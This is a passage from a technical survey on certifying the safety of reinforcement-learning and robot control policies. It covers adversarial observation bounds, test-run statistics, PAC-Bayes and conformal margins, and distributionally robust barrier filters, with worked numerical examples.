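Li and colleagues replace the set of possible attacks with an ambiguity set of trajectory distributions around the unattacked distribution. Finding the worst case over this set reduces to an optimisation over two numbers, which they solve with sampled rollouts. When the budget B limits the sum of absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), they use total variation distance. With B = σ, the distance can reach 0.38, so a success probability of 0.95 could fall to 0.57. This bound is needlessly pessimistic, because the ℓ2 norm of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 norm, and the policy-smoothing formula therefore still guarantees 0.74.

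They also assume that the adversary changes only the first observation. This is harmless for ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem implies that the same distance limits hold when the adversary spreads its changes over the episode. The paper's theory also covers higher norms, but there the assumption is harder to justify, because spreading a budget over many steps can produce a larger ℓ2 change. The experiments use only ℓ1 and ℓ2.

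Li and colleagues trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion on Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing), pole balancing and a machine-maintenance problem. Risk-averse training generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large attack budgets, even when the certificate was for the ordinary average. On Lunar Lander, the bounds improved as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then got worse at −0.8.

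The maintenance problem suggests a reason. The policy uses a noisy measure of wear to choose between paying 2 for maintenance now and risking a cost of 5 after a breakdown. Risk-averse policies repair the machine earlier, so a misread wear level is less likely to change the decision. Very risk-averse policies repair it so early that the extra cost outweighs the benefit.

### Small budgets and real sensor faults

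In all the smoothing methods, the size of the attack matters only relative to the noise, and the policy has to work with that noise even without an attack. Doubling σ from 0.2 to 0.4 in the worked case improves the guarantee of 0.74 only if the success probability without an attack stays above 0.87. For Pong, where σ = 0.03 is near the limit, a budget of one σ spread evenly over 100 frames allows an ℓ2 change of 0.003 per frame. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 shades of grey, that is less than a one-shade change in a single pixel.

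A norm ball is also a poor description of many sensor faults. A raindrop on a lens changes a few pixels by a large amount, and turning the camera slightly changes almost all of them, although a person would hardly notice. Even a small constant error can exceed the budget over many steps. If a distance sensor always reads 5 cm too long, its error over 100 steps has a norm of 0.5 m. With noise of 0.2 m, this error lowers the guaranteed success probability from 0.95 to about 0.20. The later CARRL paper lists uncertainty beyond norm balls as an open problem.

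The certificates cover every error inside the ball, including errors that depend on what the policy has just done. But they assume that the dynamics are the same as in the rollouts.

### Reward bounds and safety constraints

As with the robust return, a bound on reward limits constraint violations only if the reward measures them. In the 100-step example, a guaranteed average of 87 points allows about 26% of episodes to end early, which would be unsafe if early endings are crashes.

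The policy-smoothing theorem can certify a constraint directly if success is defined as an episode with no violations. However, guaranteeing 99% safe episodes against an attack with B = σ requires the smoothed policy to be safe in about 99.956% of episodes without an attack. CROP's tree search could also check a constraint in a deterministic system small enough to search, because it visits every state the adversary could bring about.

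## Statistical guarantees from test runs

Policy smoothing counts successful rollouts to estimate how often a policy succeeds without an attack, but counting can also certify a policy directly. Engineers draw test environments independently, run the fixed policy once in each, and use the number of failures to calculate an upper bound on its failure probability. They don't need a model of the dynamics or access to the network, so the method works for policies far too large for a Lyapunov or barrier proof. But it can establish only a Level II guarantee, not a hard constraint.

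### From clean runs to a bound

If a policy fails with probability p in a random environment, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% whenever p is larger than

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

so after n clean runs, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that p is no larger than this. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which makes the bound about 3/n. Showing that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 clean rollouts.

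If the engineers chose the number of runs, n, in advance, they can still bound the failure probability p after a failure, but the bound is weaker. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which they would have a 5% chance of seeing no more failures than they observed. It is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

Tests on real robots are usually much smaller. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. The formula above gives 86.1%. The survey's bound is lower because it uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% error probability between the lower and upper bounds. Comparing policies takes more trials. Engineers need about 356 independent trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 0.6 and 0.7. When a run can earn partial credit, *How Generalizable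 Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) bounds the whole distribution of scores instead of a single success rate.

### The price of rare failures

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars, counting each mile as one run. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

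That is the minimum, since it assumes a perfect record. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

Fleets are now much larger. The robotaxi company Waymo reports over 270 million fully autonomous miles by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million required in the RAND calculation. That requirement assumes no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million miles.

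The record is more informative about less rare events. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. This implies about 3 such crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. If the human benchmark is exact, Waymo's true rate is at most about 13% of the human rate, with 95% confidence. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

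### Sampling dangerous cases more often

In a simulator, engineers can reduce the number of test runs they need by generating dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality. Suppose one trip in 10,000 is on ice, and a policy crashes on a tenth of those trips and never otherwise. Its overall crash rate is 1 in 100,000 trips. To estimate this rate to within 20%, engineers need to see about 96 crashes, which takes 9.6 million ordinary runs. If they simulate only icy trips, 960 runs are enough. They then multiply the crash rate on ice by 1/10,000 to get the overall rate.

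The general method, importance sampling, draws environments from a distribution in which failures are common and weights each failure by the ratio of its environment's true probability to its probability in the test. Engineers must therefore know the true probabilities. If one trip in 1,000 is actually icy, the estimate above is ten times too low, and more simulated runs won't correct the error.

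Importance sampling also requires engineers to know roughly where the failures are. Suppose low sun causes one more crash per 100,000 trips, doubling the true crash rate. A test with 960 icy trips and a few hundred ordinary ones would almost certainly miss the problem. Ruling out an unsuspected cause at that rate still takes about 300,000 crash-free ordinary runs, so importance sampling saves the most runs when engineers already understand the danger.

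Multilevel splitting requires less knowledge of what causes failures. It saves the runs that come closest to a failure and restarts copies of them with fresh random noise. Suppose a car must pass through six levels of closeness to collide, and a tenth of the runs at each level reach the next. The collision probability is then one in a million. With 1,000 runs per level, the estimate has a standard error of about 23% in the ideal case. Ordinary sampling would need about 19 million runs for the same precision. The simulator must be able to restart from a saved state, and engineers need a measure of closeness that increases as a run approaches failure. If a car drives normally until its camera fails, its earlier behaviour doesn't show that a failure is near.

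### PAC-Bayes: paying for the choice of policy

The binomial bound applies to a policy chosen before the test. If engineers test 20 policies in separate batches of environments, and all 20 are just short of the target, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. They can correct for this by dividing the 5% error probability equally among the 20 policies. The zero-failure bound then rises from about 3/n to 6/n.

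PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extends this correction to neural networks, which offer infinitely many policies to choose from. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, use it to train and certify a policy on the same environments:

1. Choose a probability distribution P₀ over policies before seeing any training environments.
2. Run policies in N independent training environments, and shift to a distribution P that gives more weight to those with low cost.
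3. Draw the policy to deploy from P.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments,

true cost ≤ training cost + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N) )

where both costs are averages over P and lie between 0 and 1. If a run costs 1 when the robot collides and 0 otherwise, the true cost is the collision probability in a new environment. The KL term measures how far training has moved from the original distribution. Training minimises the whole right-hand side, so it makes a large change only if this lowers the training cost enough.

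With 50 policies and equal initial weights, putting all the weight on one policy gives a KL term of ln 50, or 3.9. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is 0.08, so a training cost of 0.08 guarantees a true cost of at most 0.16. A tighter version of the theorem, which Majumdar and colleagues use for their final certificates, lowers this bound to 0.13.

They tested the method on a simulated ground robot that steers between cylinders using 20 distance readings. The method had 50 policies to choose from, and the bounds hold with 99% confidence. The last column gives estimates from 100,000 new environments.

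| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate at most | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

More environments mainly tightened the certificate and hardly improved the policy.

For a small Parrot Swing drone, 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 flights around obstacles it had not met in training. This result is consistent with the guarantee but supports it only weakly, because 18 successes in 20 flights show only that the success rate is above about 72%. The drone also carried no obstacle sensor. A motion-capture system tracked the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured.

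In another simulation, Majumdar and colleagues trained a neural network to grasp objects. With 2,000 training objects, the certificate guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6%, and the policy grasped 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. A binomial bound from that test alone would guarantee about 79% at the same 99% confidence. PAC-Bayes doesn't require engineers to set aside test objects, but if they can spare some, a separate test may give a better certificate.

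The difference also matters for low failure rates. Suppose engineers pick one of 50 policies, and that policy never fails in training. To certify a failure rate below 0.001 with 99% confidence, the tighter PAC-Bayes bound needs about 14,000 training environments, while a separate test needs about 4,600 runs without a failure.

### Conformal prediction: a margin for the planner

The methods described so far certify a complete policy, whereas conformal prediction certifies a bound on the error of a predictor, such as a network that forecasts where pedestrians will walk. A planner can use this bound as a safety margin. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) calculate the margin from recordings that were not used to train the predictor.

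For each of k recordings, they measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and sort these errors. For a failure probability δ, the margin is the error with rank

(k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 recordings and δ = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest error, say 0.6 m. If the new pedestrian comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, so it is at most 0.6 m with probability at least 95%. This holds however poor the predictor is, but a worse predictor gives a wider margin.

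This probability is an average over both possible sets of recordings and new pedestrians. With 99 recordings, about one set in twenty gives a margin that covers less than 91% of new errors. With more recordings, coverage varies less from set to set.

A planner has to be safe at every step, so Lindemann and colleagues divide δ by the number of steps. For 20 steps and δ = 0.05, each step gets 0.0025. The rule then needs at least 399 recordings, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of recorded errors and the margin becomes infinite. At each step, the planner keeps the car at least the margin plus the required safety distance from the predicted positions. If all the errors stay within their margins, the car keeps its safety distance throughout.

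The theorem also assumes that the planner can find a permitted path at every step and that the car doesn't influence the pedestrians. Wide margins can violate the first assumption by leaving a car in a crowd with no permitted path.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the planner in the driving simulator CARLA, at a junction with four pedestrians. They used 1,500 recordings to calculate the margins and set δ to 0.05. The car broke the safety distance in one of 100 test runs. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this controller, because each run had 60 planning steps and they calculated the margins for only 30. They also let the planner relax its distance constraint when necessary, because the simulated car didn't move exactly as the planner's model predicted. The test is still good evidence by itself, since one violation in 100 independent runs puts the violation rate below about 4.7% with 95%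 confidence.

### How the guarantees fail

All these bounds assume independent samples, and a test may have far fewer independent samples than runs. Suppose engineers make 100 runs a day for 30 days, and whether the robot fails depends only on the light that day. If no run fails, they have 3,000 clean runs but only about 30 independent tests, so the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. *Physical AI* warns that shared equipment, shared operators and continuous operation can all correlate robot trials. Similarly, in conformal prediction, 50 predictions about one pedestrian do not count as 50 independent recordings.

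Engineers can also invalidate a bound by deciding when to stop after seeing the results. Certifying a failure rate below 5% takes 59 clean runs. If they start counting again after every failure, a policy that fails 10% of the time will eventually pass, after about 5,000 runs on average. Fixing the policy after a failure and repeating the test in the same environments has a similar effect, because the policy is now fitted to the test. Even changing how often the controller acts creates a new system to test.

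Sequential tests allow early stopping because they account for repeated checks of the data. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that compares robot policies using up to 32% fewer trials than alternatives with the same error control. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to scores that record more than success or failure.

Simulated runs certify performance only in the simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines whether many simulated runs can supplement a few real ones and still give a valid confidence interval for the real robot. One way to combine them is to test the policy in some environments both in simulation and on the real robot. Suppose the policy succeeds in 96% of 10,000 simulated environments. In 100 environments tested both ways, the real robot fails in 5 where the simulated one succeeds, and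 the reverse never happens. Subtracting this difference of 5 percentage points gives a corrected estimate of 91%, which is about as precise as an estimate from 170 real runs.

This helps much less with rare failures. If the simulated and real robots both succeed in all 100 paired environments, the real robot could still fail in up to 3% of environments where the simulated one succeeds. More simulator runs alone would not lower that figure.

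Conformal margins are also less reliable when people react to the robot. If a car drives closer to pedestrians than the cars in the recordings did, the pedestrians may step back or stop, and the prediction errors measured on those recordings no longer apply. Recomputing the margins from new recordings changes how the car drives, which may change the pedestrians' behaviour again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this problem.

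Finally, deployment environments may come from a different distribution than the test environments. Suppose a policy always fails in one type of environment, which makes up 0.05% of the test distribution but 5% of deployment environments. A certified failure rate of at most 0.1% is correct for the test distribution, but in deployment the policy fails at 50 times that rate. Waymo's 270 million miles come from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, so they provide very little evidence about driving on snow.

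## Guarantees when the deployment distribution is unknown

Engineers can extend a certified failure rate to deployment if they can bound how far the deployment distribution is from the test distribution. For a policy that rarely fails, even a small ambiguity set (the set of distributions within that bound) can greatly weaken the certificate.

### How a small shift weakens a certificate

Suppose a policy has a certified failure rate of at most 0.001 per episode. If the deployment distribution is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the one used for certification, the bound becomes 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, eleven times the certified bound.

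With a KL limit, the calculation takes one more step. If the failure probability rises from p to q, the divergence from the deployment distribution to the test distribution is at least

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.001 and a limit of K = 0.01, q can reach about 0.008. The simpler bound used earlier, which adds √(K/2) to p, gives 0.072, so solving for q directly is worthwhile.

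Both limits so far apply to whole episodes. If the limit applies to each step instead, the shifts accumulate. A KL divergence of 0.01 at each of 100 steps can add up to 1 over the episode. With a total variation distance of 0.01 per step, an adversary can disturb 63% of 100-step episodes, as calculated earlier.

| Limit on the shift | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| No shift | 0.001 |
| KL 0.01 per episode | 0.008 |
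| Total variation 0.01 per episode | 0.011 |
| KL 0.01 per step, 100 steps | 0.22 |
| Total variation 0.01 per step, 100 steps | 0.64 |

Making up for distribution shift with more testing can take a very large number of runs. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.001 after a KL shift of 0.01, the policy would need a test failure rate of about 1.7 in 100 million, which takes around 180 million runs without a failure to show. After a total variation shift of 0.01, no amount of testing can guarantee a rate of 0.001, because the bound can't fall below 0.01.

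### What each distance leaves out

Suppose engineers record the deceleration of 20 cars. One brakes at 5.0 m/s² and the others at 6, and a car hits the wall if it brakes at less than 4.8. A KL set around these recordings contains only distributions over the two recorded values, because putting probability on any other value makes the divergence infinite. The failure probability is therefore zero for every distribution in the set, however large its radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover a car whose worn brakes deliver only 4.7 m/s².

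A Wasserstein set includes the worn brake. Moving the 5% of probability at 5.0 to just below 4.8 shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 m/s², so a radius of only 0.01 m/s² permits 5% failures.

This calculation uses the order-1 distance, which averages how far the probability moves. The order-∞ distance is the longest move. With a radius of 0.01, an order-∞ set permits no failures here, because no recorded value may move by more than 0.01. But it excludes changes in how often known conditions occur. If wet roads at 4 m/s² become 11% of trips instead of 10%, and dry roads stay at 6 m/s², then 1% of the probability moves by 2 m/s², which gives an order-1 distance of 0.02 and an order-∞ distance of 2.

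A Wasserstein distance also requires a sensible scale for comparing outcomes. If a disturbance combines errors in speed and turning rate, measuring the turning rate in degrees instead of radians makes its errors about 57 times as large numerically, so they count for more in the distance. Pixel differences are a poor scale for camera images for the same reason that norm balls describe camera faults poorly.

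### Lyapunov functions for a set of distributions

*Distributionally Robust Lyapunov Function Search Under Uncertainty* (Long, Yi and colleagues, 2022) uses a Wasserstein set in a Lyapunov proof. The system's state x changes at the rate f(x) + d(x)ξ, where f and d are known and ξ is a disturbance with N recorded samples. The Lyapunov function V must decrease with probability at least 1 − ε under every distribution within order-1 Wasserstein distance r of the samples' empirical distribution.

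They replace this requirement with a stricter one based on CVaR, which is easier to compute. If ε is at most 1/N, and apart from a small extra margin, it becomes

max over i of V̇(x, ξᵢ) + (r/ε) S(x) ≤ 0

where V̇ is the rate of change of V and S(x) measures how strongly the disturbance can affect it. V must therefore fall for every recorded disturbance and for every other disturbance within r/ε of one. This is the farthest that an adversary with budget r can move a fraction ε of the probability. In the braking example, 0.01/0.05 gives the same 0.2 m/s² as before. If the designer tolerates only 0.1% failures, the margin becomes 0.01/0.001 = 10 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver.

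For polynomial dynamics, sum-of-squares optimisation can find a V that satisfies the condition in every state. Long and colleagues also train neural Lyapunov functions, but they only penalise violations at sampled states, which does not prove that the condition holds in every state.

They tested both versions on a system with two state variables, using nine recorded disturbances, ε = 0.1 and r = 0.25. They then drew 5,000 disturbances from each of two other distributions. The table gives the share of disturbances for which V did not decrease at one or more points in the tested region.

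| Training | Polynomial V, uniform test | Polynomial V, Gaussian test | Neural V, uniform test | Neural V, Gaussian test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores disturbances | 14.3% | 12.1% | 31.8% | 16.7% |
| Uses recorded samples only | 11.8% | 8.3% | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Uses the ambiguity set | 0.02% | 5.2% | 0% | 3.2% |

The ambiguity set clearly helped, but the theorem doesn't explain these results. The recorded samples came from a distribution with component means of 5 and 3, while the uniform test distribution had means of 2.5 and 1.5. The distance between these distributions is therefore at least 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, which is sixteen times the radius. The margin of r/ε = 2.5 around each sample probably accounts for much of the success.

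The condition also applies to each state separately, so a probability of 90% in each state doesn't guarantee that 90% of trajectories converge.

### Barrier conditions from noisy sensors

The same group (Long, Yi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to wheeled robots in *Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments*. They treat noisy laser measurements and position estimates as samples of the barrier function. Their filter requires the barrier condition to hold with a chosen probability for every distribution near the samples. It doesn't need an accurate map or a separate model of the noise.

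Suppose the car from the earlier example uses such a filter. At 12 m/s, with assumed brakes of 4 m/s², the earlier barrier condition requires a deceleration of at least 4(1 − h/12), where h is the margin left after a full stop. Suppose ten measurements give values of h around 2 m, with a minimum of 1.8 m. With r = 0.05 m and ε = 0.1, a condition like the Lyapunov one subtracts r/ε = 0.5 m from the minimum, leaving 1.3 m. The car must then brake at 3.57 m/s², compared with 3.33 m/s² if h were known to be 2 m.

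With a radius of 0.2 m, the filter would subtract 2 m and require a deceleration of 4.07 m/s², which the brakes can't supply. In their barrier paper, Long and colleagues acknowledge that a barrier filter may have no solution when the controls are limited. They also note that the theory assumes continuous time, while a computer updates the action at a fixed rate.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control Barrier Function using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Chriat and Sun (2023) calculate the worst-case CVaR of the safety constraint over a Wasserstein set, then apply the barrier condition to that value. They test this in simulation on first- and second-order systems. *Distributionally Safe Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainty* (2023) combines barrier functions and distributionally robust optimisation with reinforcement learning.

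### Cost limits under uncertain dynamics

A constrained decision process can also take a worst case over dynamics. The problem becomes

maximise over π [ min over P of J(π, P) ] subject to max over P of J_c(π, P) ≤ d

For a fixed policy and a rectangular uncertainty set, engineers can find the highest expected cost with an update like the robust Bellman update:

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) C(s′)

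where C(s′) is the average of C(s′, a′) over the policy's actions. The resulting C bounds the cost under every law in the set. For example, if the policy never crashes in the nominal model and each step has a total variation radius of 0.001, the bound over 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095 expected collisions. This just meets the earlier limit of 0.1. But the set is very pessimistic, since it allows a parked car to collide with the wall.

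Chi and colleagues describe the robust update for rewards only. When there is also a cost limit, the law that gives the lowest return may not be the one that gives the highest cost. Suppose a policy earns 80 points without collisions under law A, and 100 points with a 20% collision rate under law B. With a penalty of λ = 50 per collision, the penalised returns are 80 and 90. An adversary that minimises the penalised return chooses law A, under which the policy has no collisions, even though it breaks the cost limit under law B.

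Subtracting a penalty from the reward and running a robust algorithm doesn't certify that the policy stays within the cost limit. The designer has to calculate the worst-case cost separately and use it to adjust the penalty weight λ.

### Wider margins for conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs a small change to allow for a bounded shift. In the earlier example, the 95th smallest of 99 prediction errors was 0.6 m, and a new pedestrian's error stayed below it with probability at least 95%. If the deployment distribution is within a total variation distance of 0.02 of the calibration distribution, this probability could drop to 93%. Choosing the 97th smallest error restores the 95% guarantee. If the shift is instead bounded by a KL divergence of 0.01, the guarantee requires the 98th smallest. If the total variation distance could be 0.05 or more, no finite margin chosen this way guarantees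 95%.

For a plan with many steps, applying the allowance once to the whole run is better than applying it at each step. With a total variation limit of 0.02 on the run and a 5% failure budget, subtracting 2% once leaves 3% to divide among the steps. Over 20 steps, each gets 0.15%, which requires at least 666 recordings, compared with 399 without a shift. Subtracting 2% at each step would not work, because it exceeds each step's original share of 0.25%.

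If the shift instead means that every error may grow by up to 0.1 m, engineers can widen the 0.6 m margin to 0.7 m. Conformal bounds can also describe errors in the robot's own state estimate. In their barrier paper, Long and colleagues mention that Yang and colleagues used such bounds to design a robust barrier controller.

### A backup filter with a raised threshold

Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, avoid optimising a whole trajectory against a worst-case distribution. Their filter, DRS-gatekeeper, lets the ordinary policy run as long as possible and then switches to a backup policy. It only has to choose the switching time, so the search has one dimension. At each call, it works as follows:

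1. List M possible switching times, starting with the present step.
2. For each one, simulate N rollouts with disturbances from the nominal distribution, using the ordinary policy before the switch and the backup after it.
3. Count the rollouts whose smallest safety margin is at most Lr, where r is the radius of an order-∞ Wasserstein set and L limits how much the margin can change per unit of disturbance.
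4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the probability of such a rollout, with a correction for testing M candidates.
5. Choose the latest switching time whose bound is low enough, or keep the previous choice if there is none.

Nominal samples are sufficient because the test uses the raised threshold Lr. The order-∞ distance pairs every real disturbance sequence with a nominal one at most r away, so their safety margins differ by at most Lr. If the real sequence causes a failure, the paired nominal sequence has a margin of at most Lr, so the test counts it as a failure.

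Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s, 20.5 m from the wall, and the backup policy is full braking. At 5 m/s², the lowest deceleration in the nominal samples, the car needs 14.4 m to stop. After coasting for five steps of 0.1 s, it would be 14.5 m from the wall, so it would stop in every nominal rollout with at least 0.1 m to spare. But with r = 0.1, the real deceleration might be only 4.9 m/s², and the car would need 14.7 m. If decelerations never fall below 4 m/s², L is 4.5 and the threshold is 0.45 m. The filter therefore rejects the fifth step of coasting and accepts the fourth, which leaves the car 15.7 m from the wall.

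The theorem assumes that the designer knows r and L and has a backup policy that keeps the system in a safe region with probability at least 1 − α. With confidence 1 − δ, the chosen switching time then keeps the system safe at all future times with probability at least 1 − ε. In one experiment, Cherenson and colleagues used ε = 0.05, α = 0.025, δ = 0.01 and 50 candidate switching times with 1,000 rollouts each. With these settings, the filter accepts a switching time only if at most 9 of its 1,000 rollouts fall below the threshold.

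#### Three simulated systems

The first test system was a vehicle that had to avoid two obstacles and couldn't slow below 9 m/s. To check the theorem, Cherenson and colleagues ran the filter once in each of 100 trials, with δ = 0.1. Across the values of r and ε they tested, 94% to 100% of the chosen switching times met the safety requirement, above the required 90%.

In a comparison of complete runs from 25 starting states, the new filter was safe in 96%. The original gatekeeper, which ignores random disturbances, and the barrier filter from Long and colleagues' 2024 paper were each safe in 16%. A predictive controller based on Wasserstein sets was safe in 28% and took 7.3 s per calculation, compared with about 0.02 s for the new filter. For the barrier filter and the predictive controller, a failure to find any solution counted as unsafe. The difference in safety is large, but 24 safe runs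 out of 25 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%.

The second system was a simulated Formula 1 car driving half a lap of the Barcelona circuit. Under realistic model errors, the ordinary controller completed 76% of 50 runs safely, and the filter raised this to 92%. Average speed fell only from 52.5 to 51.6 m/s. The third system was an F-16 fighter jet flying low through a canyon, where the filter raised the safety rate from 40% to 88% over 50 runs.

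Cherenson and colleagues had no formally verified backup policy for the racing car or the jet, so their theory guarantees safety only up to the end of the simulated horizon. For the car, this horizon was ten steps of 0.05 s. At 52 m/s, the car covers 26 m in that time and can't slow to the backup's target speed of 6 m/s. They also estimated L from 100 recorded laps instead of proving it.

A larger ambiguity set made the first vehicle more cautious. Raising r from 0.01 to 0.5 increased its average time to the goal from 7.5 to 10.1 s, while the share of safe runs rose only from 92% to 96%. Tightening ε from 0.05 to 0.01 kept the vehicle on the backup policy throughout, so it never reached the goal.

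### Choosing the radius

Long and colleagues' Lyapunov paper gives a formula for choosing the radius from data. For m disturbance components, with m greater than 2, and a large enough number of samples N,

r = ( ln(c₁/α) / (c₂N) )^(1/m)

where α is the accepted probability that the samples are misleading. Halving the radius takes 2ᵐ times as many samples, or 64 times for six components. For the racing car, three model errors at each of ten steps make 30 numbers per rollout. If engineers treated each rollout as one sample, halving the radius would take over a billion times as much data. They could avoid this by estimating the errors one step at a time if the steps were independent, but the car's errors depend on its recent control inputs.

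More data can make the simple Lyapunov condition harder to satisfy, because it requires ε to be at most 1/N. With three components, a thousand times as many samples reduce r by a factor of 10 but ε by a factor of 1,000, so the margin r/ε grows a hundredfold. The formula also contains constants c₁ and c₂ that depend on how heavy the distribution's tails are, which engineers usually don't know. Long and colleagues set the radius by hand in their experiments, and Cherenson and colleagues suggest treating it as a tuning parameter if it is unknown. For order-∞ sets, no finite radius is large enough when disturbances have no maximum size, because every finite set of samples is then infinitely far from the true distribution.

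The formula also covers only sampling error, so engineers need other evidence about the shift itself, such as variation between earlier deployments. Suppose they measure the distance from the nominal distribution to the distribution at each of 19 previous sites. If a new site is comparable to these, its distance exceeds all 19 with probability at most 1/20, so a radius equal to the largest distance covers the new site with probability at least 95%. Engineers could instead measure distances between distributions of safety margins rather than of full disturbance sequences. This needs far less data because each margin is a single number, but they would have to repeat the measurements for each new policy because its margins would differ.

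#### Using knowledge of what can change

An adversary can use the full radius of the uncertainty set to shift probability toward the outcomes that hurt the policy most, while real shifts are usually less targeted. Knowing which conditions can change may therefore allow a much smaller set.

Suppose a policy fails on 0.01% of dry trips and 0.5% of wet ones, and 10% of test trips are wet. Its average failure rate is 0.059%. If the share of wet trips can rise to 20% but nothing else changes, the failure rate can rise to 0.108%. That shift has a total variation distance of 0.1 from the test distribution. If deployment could follow any distribution within that distance, the failure rate could exceed 10%. The tighter bound requires separate tests on wet and dry roads, and it doesn't cover ice.

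### Shift caused by the policy

A policy can change the distribution it encounters. Cherenson and colleagues partly account for this by letting the disturbance distribution depend on the state and control input. The simulation can then include, for example, larger tyre errors under hard braking. But the radius must still cover the model's errors for every switching time the filter considers.

People who react to a robot are harder to model, though a limit on how strongly they react can help. Suppose a car uses a safety margin of 0.6 m, new recordings show that it needs 0.7 m, and widening the margin raises the required margin by at most half the increase. A margin of 0.8 m is then enough, because the extra 0.2 m raises the requirement by at most 0.1 m, from 0.7 to 0.8 m. This argument doesn't give a safe margin if each extra metre raises the requirement by a metre or more. Engineers would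 also have to justify the assumed limit on the reaction, perhaps with recordings at several different margins.

### Shift over time

If a distribution drifts slowly, a certificate can have an expiry date. For example, brakes that deliver at least 5.0 m/s² of deceleration today and lose at most 0.01 m/s² a week stay above the critical 4.8 m/s² for 20 weeks. After that, engineers have to measure them again.

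*Distributional robustness in minimax linear quadratic control with Wasserstein distance* (2021) allows a different disturbance distribution at each step. It uses Wasserstein sets and provides a performance guarantee for new disturbances, along with stability results. The method applies to linear dynamics with quadratic costs.

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the safety margin as errors arrive. Dixit and colleagues used it to plan paths around moving agents, according to Long and colleagues' barrier paper. In the usual version, when a prediction error exceeds the margin (a miss), the algorithm lowers the failure probability used to set the next margin, which widens it. When an error falls within the margin, the algorithm raises that probability slightly. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.005, the share of misses after T predictions can exceed the target by at most about 191/T,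 however the distribution changes. After 10,000 predictions, that is at most about 6.9% misses. But the guarantee still allows misses to cluster, such as ten in a row while a car passes a school, and the algorithm reacts only after a miss has happened.

A guarantee for a single decision weakens over repeated decisions, even without drift. Cherenson and colleagues' theorem applies to one call of the filter, and in their closed-loop tests with ε = 0.1, only 80% of 25 runs were safe and feasible. They suggest dividing the allowed failure probability and the confidence error among all calls. The racing car needs about 900 calls for half a lap, so keeping both totals at 0.1 would require at least 100,000 rollouts without a failure for each of ten candidate switching times, instead of the 1,000 used in the experiment.

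### Adding ambiguity sets to neural verifiers

A verifier could replace the sampled checks that Long and colleagues use for neural Lyapunov functions. Their distributionally robust condition is an inequality in the state, and verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can check inequalities over whole boxes of states. With nine samples and two disturbance components, the verifier would have to check 36 inequalities. Each contains the neural network's gradient, so the verifier would also need tight bounds on that gradient.

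The supermartingale certificates for random dynamics need only one extra term. Suppose the expected value of V at the next step changes by at most L_V r when the noise distribution moves by an order-1 distance r. If V falls by 0.05 on average under the nominal distribution, with L_V = 2 and r = 0.02, it still falls by at least 0.01 on average under every distribution in the set. With r = 0.03, the proof fails because the possible change of 0.06 exceeds the nominal decrease.

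A stronger safety guarantee makes V more sensitive to a shift. V must rise from at most 1 in the starting states to at least λ in the unsafe ones, and the guaranteed success probability is 1 − 1/λ. If these regions are 5 m apart and noise moves the robot directly, V must rise by at least (λ − 1)/5 per metre somewhere between them. For a 90% guarantee, that is 1.8 per metre, so a shift with a radius of 0.01 m can add 0.018 to V per step. For a 99% guarantee, the figures are 19.8 and 0.198. Training could make V fall faster to compensate, but only if the policy has enough control over the system.

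### How the maximum-entropy set compares

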